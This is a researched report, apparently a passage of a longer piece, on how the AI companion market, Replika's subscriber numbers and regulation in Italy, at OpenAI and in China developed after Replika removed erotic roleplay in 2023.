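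The Reddit data can't show how many users moved to rival apps. Chang and colleagues' two topics on alternatives and migration add up to 260 posts, about 8 percent of the 3,292 they analysed. These posts cover eight years and several apps, and some are about missing features rather than moving. The data also can't be used to follow people from one app to another, because 97 percent of the users posted in only one forum. The researchers discarded any post that didn't explicitly state a relationship, so the seven posts they kept from r/ReplikaRefuge are almost no guide to the forum's size.

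The data suggest that Replika kept a large following. Half of all the posts came from the main r/replika forum, the latest in August 2025, and another 204 came from r/ReplikaOfficial, where the first post dates from December 2023. Several users said they left an app because they could not reach its staff or understand its rules, but they did not give up on AI romance altogether.

Any count would also depend on what leaving means. Some of the people Lopez Torres interviewed deleted their accounts, including an older user who thought that "a clean break seemed best". Others cancelled their subscriptions but kept the app, because deleting the account would have destroyed the companion. One described putting his Replika away until Luka fixed it. Luka would have lost these people's money but could still have counted them among its total users. Others may have used two apps at once, as the person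 who compared Paradot with Replika perhaps did, and would appear in both companies' figures.

Some users also came back to Replika. Al-Sibai reports that some of those who had moved to Soulmate stayed there after Luka restored ERP, which implies that others did not. Kuyda said that a "low single-digit percent" of eligible users switched to the older version in the first weekend, but most of them may never have left Replika. Even after Luka offered the older version, many of the users Lopez Torres interviewed felt that their companions were still not the same, and this made them less willing to keep paying.

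## What changed in the companion market afterwards

By its own count, Replika did not lose paying customers overall. In July 2023 it claimed 500,000 subscribers (Kahn, 2023, *Stigma of dating a chatbot will fade, Replika CEO predicts*), twice the number it had given Tong four months earlier. Some subscribers could still have left for rival apps while a larger number joined, and the company may have changed how it counted.

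| Date | Users | Paying subscribers |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 2 million in total | 250,000 |
| July 2023 | 2 million active | 500,000 |
| June 2024 | 2 million | 500,000 |
| Mid-2026 | more than 42 million registered | not given |

The figures in Fortune (2024) are the same as those from eleven months earlier, so either Replika had stopped growing or the numbers were out of date. The latest figure Replika advertises, "more than 42 million users worldwide", is a different measure because it counts registered users, according to *Are Chatbots Better Partners?* (Ellerton, 2026). That total presumably includes people who tried the app once and people who left in 2023, so it doesn't show that active use has grown twentyfold.

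### Replika after the reversal

When Luka gave legacy users the old version back, it promised newer users a separate app for romance. Kahn reported that by July 2023 it had created a spin-off brand, a dating simulator called Blush.

Replika's split between legacy and new users lasted at least until February 2024, when the Mozilla Foundation's privacy review *Replika* described sexual content as available "for legacy users only". Other sources say access depends on payment. An undated guide for parents by the phone company Vodafone says the paid "Romantic Partner" setting allows roleplay that can include adult themes, and that filters block adult content in the free version. An article carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre also places sexual roleplay behind the paywall. Some users complained that their chatbots "teased" them with the prospect of more intimate conversations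 if they subscribed.

Replika's own help page, *How do I change my relationship status*, promises subscribers "romantic conversations" but doesn't mention sex. In September 2026, Desde Abajo's *Mi novia es una IA y me ha dejado* reported that Replika said it had limited explicit romantic content and added warnings about emotional dependence. Paying adults can probably still have some sexual roleplay whenever they joined, but none of these sources gives the date Luka dropped the sign-up cut-off or makes clear how explicit the chatbots are now allowed to be.

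Dmytro Klochko became Replika's chief executive in 2025. Under him, Luka released Replika 2.0, which it calls the first full rebuild in the app's history, with a new memory system, lifelike avatars and video calls. Klochko wrote that the aim was to help users "flourish in real life", for instance by nudging them to contact people they care about. This is very different from the adverts for "hot roleplay", but close to the "helpful supportive friend" that Kuyda described to Tong in 2023. Kuyda has another company, Wabi, which opened an AI assistant for group chats to the public in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Replika Founder Opens Wabi's AI Assistant for Group Chats* (2026).

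A complete rebuild also carries the same risk Luka took in 2023, that users will not recognise their companions. Replika's summary of the new version does not mention a way to keep the old one.

### How the rivals presented themselves

Nomi's marketing emphasised memory and personality. *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) quotes its slogan, "an AI Companion with Memory and a Soul", alongside Replika's, "the AI companion who cares". According to Axios' *The AI boyfriend business is booming*, Nomi ran on the company's own language model, based on several open-source models, and its chatbots could remember past conversations and details about their users. One woman with 23 Nomis said this memory was key to her relationships with them.

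Nomi's emphasis on memory would have appealed to people who had seen their Replika's personality change. But chatbots were often forgetful, and any developer could have seen a selling point in fixing that. Nomi's chief executive, Alex Cardinell, told Axios that the app was meant to fill gaps where human company might be unavailable, such as late-night conversations or roleplay. He doesn't mention Replika in the published interview.

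The evidence for Kindroid, Chai and Paradot comes from users, not the companies. Features such as Kindroid's backstories and Chai's loose moderation help explain why a dissatisfied Replika user might have chosen one of these apps, but they don't show what the developers intended. A backstory field is also useful for inventing a new character, and light moderation may just mean that a company has spent little on it.

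### Character.AI's different course

Character.AI was tightening its filters at about the same time as Luka. Tong reported in March 2023 that Character.AI had recently removed pornographic content from its app and soon afterwards raised more than $200 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. According to her unnamed source, the deal valued the company at about $1 billion. After the article appeared, a spokesperson said that Character.AI "does not, nor have they ever, supported pornographic content".

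The two accounts are compatible if "supported" means "permitted". Users could have had sexual conversations that the company never approved, until better filters stopped them. People clearly wanted such conversations. The web analytics firm Similarweb found that a sexual fetish site sent more visitors to Character.AI than any other site did. The makers of Kuki, another chatbot, told Tong that a quarter of its more than one billion messages had been sexual or romantic, although they had designed it to deflect advances.

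Character.AI raised a very large sum with a sexual filter in place, just as Replika's users were protesting against theirs. The filter may have helped it get the money, since the order of events fits and many investors are reluctant to fund pornography, but Andreessen Horowitz declined to comment, and 65 million visits in a month would have attracted investors anyway. Character.AI had an easier time with its own users in one respect, because it had never sold them sexual roleplay as part of a subscription.

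### Did the episode reshape the market?

The direct evidence that the removal affected the companion market is that some Replika users moved to other apps, and the best-documented case is Soulmate. Their move gave a few small companies early customers, some of whom already knew how to maintain a companion and were willing to pay for one.

The claim that the removal reshaped the market goes much further, because it means that companies launched apps or changed their policies in response to what Luka did. A founder's statement to that effect would be good evidence, as would a rival's announcement in February or March 2023 that it was relaxing its rules to attract Replika users. Neither has come to light for Nomi, Kindroid, Chai or Paradot. The closest evidence is Soulmate's reported tool for importing details from Replika chats, but Soulmate closed within months.

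The number of companion apps grew. Andreessen Horowitz's list of the 100 leading consumer apps that use generative AI included two companion apps in 2023, and eight more appeared for the first time in 2024, Axios reported. The firm had a stake in Character.AI, so it had reason to be enthusiastic about the sector. Axios doesn't name the eight newcomers, so the count can't show how any one of Replika's rivals fared.

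Better and cheaper language models would probably have produced much of this growth even if Luka had not removed erotic roleplay. Nomi could build on open-source models instead of training one from scratch. Investors had put more than $5.1 billion into generative AI since the start of 2022, according to figures Tong cites from the data company Pitchbook, and Character.AI had grown enormously before Replika's filter appeared. Muldoon and Parke attribute the market's growth to loneliness and a decline in public services, and note that interest in AI companions had already surged during the pandemic.

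The rise from 2023 to 2024 doesn't show which explanation matters more, because the new models and the removal arrived within a few months of each other. The models made it possible for many companies to offer a convincing companion, and the removal led some people to look for a new one that spring. If users leaving Replika had been the main source of growth, its subscriber numbers should have fallen, but by its own count they doubled. Luka may have prevented a larger exodus by quickly restoring ERP, but that would also have reduced the removal's lasting effect on the market.

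### The Italian case after 2023

In spring 2023 Luka asked the Garante twice to lift the February order, and it attended a hearing on 31 May. The authority suspended the order on 22 June on six conditions, which Garante Privacy sets out in the 2025 decision. By 28 July, Luka had to:

- show people in Italy an updated privacy policy before they signed up
- add an age check to every registration page
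- stop minors it had turned away from immediately entering a different date of birth
- give users in Italy an easy way to see, correct and delete their data, and to object to its use

Luka also had to submit two plans before it reopened the service in Italy, one for keeping out people under 18 and one for letting users flag inappropriate replies. Separately from these conditions, it committed to offering no sexual chat there. Luka argued that requiring a payment card for the paid romantic version would provide an additional age check. On 14 July it told the Garante that it had met all six conditions.

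The Garante still fined Luka €5 million for its earlier conduct. It made the decision on 10 April 2025 and announced it on 19 May in a press release, Garante privacy's *AI* (2025). The authority upheld most of its 2023 complaints, including those about the privacy policy and the missing age checks. Luka had told the Garante in May 2023 that its mobile app included an age gate, but it offered no defence on age checks after the authority brought formal charges. The Garante dropped its complaint about children's consent, reasoning that Luka did not offer the service to minors.

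The newer age checks were easy to get around. Someone who had signed up with a false date of birth could later enter the real one and keep the account. The 24-hour block on a second attempt did not work in a browser's private mode. If a user said they were under 18, the app only asked them to confirm that they were over 18. The Garante gave Luka 30 days to correct these faults and the remaining problems with its privacy policy, which was still only in English.

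The decision treats sexually explicit replies as a danger to children, and none of the infringements was about erotic roleplay between a chatbot and an adult.

Luka has challenged the decision in court. An undated notice on the Garante's website lists the challenge as pending, and no ruling is known. The Garante has opened a separate investigation into how Luka developed and trained the language model behind Replika. It asked the company what kinds of personal data it had used, how it had assessed the risks, and whether it had anonymised the data.

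### Later moves from ChatGPT and Chinese services

People with companions on ChatGPT went through a similar disruption in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. *Large Language Lovers* draws on 41,867 posts and comments from a Reddit forum for people with AI partners, 43 survey responses and 13 interviews. Participants found model changes and new restrictions more disruptive than disapproval from friends or the public, and some moved their companions to other services.

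OpenAI also changed course on sexual content. In October 2025 it announced that ChatGPT would allow mature material for age-verified adults, but in March 2026 it abandoned this "adult mode", partly because of concerns about emotional over-attachment and other harms. The researchers note that general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT were by then becoming more popular for companionship. Replika's filter can hardly explain that shift, since people already had these chatbots for other purposes.

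In China, several companies withdrew companions at about the same time. On 10 April 2026 five state agencies issued rules for services that offer sustained emotional interaction with a simulated personality, and the rules took effect on 15 July. *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines the reaction in 89 posts and more than 3,400 comments and replies on RedNote, a Chinese social network. Some users kept their old accounts, hoping the companion would return, some moved to another app, and some rebuilt the companion on a model they ran themselves. As with Replika, saved conversations did not necessarily bring back the shared memories or the familiar manner. The researchers chose the posts for close reading, so the study doesn't show how many people did each of these things.

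Chinese users also argued over whether the regulator had required the change or the companies had chosen it, a question Replika's users had faced in 2023. The rules prohibit virtual partners and relatives for minors but contain no general ban for adults. Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba nevertheless retired the user-created characters in their general chatbots, while the companion apps Maoxiang and Xingye stayed open with restrictions on minors. Some users took this as proof that the closures were avoidable. Others replied that the services differed in their safeguards and intended users. Yuan and colleagues caution that the timing does not prove the rules caused any particular closure, and the same caution applies to Luka and the Italian order.

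### Rules on notice and export

The Chinese rules deal directly with the end of a service. Article 16 requires companies to let users copy and delete their interaction data, including chat histories, but does not require a format that another app could read. Article 20 requires companies to give notice before a service closes, or to announce the closure promptly if advance notice is impossible, but it sets no minimum notice period.

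Companies gave users very different chances to save a companion. Reports of the notice for ByteDance's Doubao had appeared by 4 July, eleven days before the shutdown, and users could view and save their histories until 15 October. Alibaba's Qianwen advised people to copy their conversations before 15 July and offered no retrieval period afterwards. Tencent's Yuanbao stopped displaying old conversations after it closed the feature on 30 June.

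A right to copy chat histories would have helped Replika users in 2023, when the app did not let them download their companion's data. The notice requirement might not have helped, because it applies when a service closes, and Luka kept Replika open while changing how its chatbots behaved. The Garante's conditions gave users in Italy easier access to their data but also did not require Luka to warn anyone before altering a companion.

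Neither the Chinese rules nor the Garante's conditions require a company to keep an earlier version running for people who want their companion back. Luka did so voluntarily for legacy users in March 2023.
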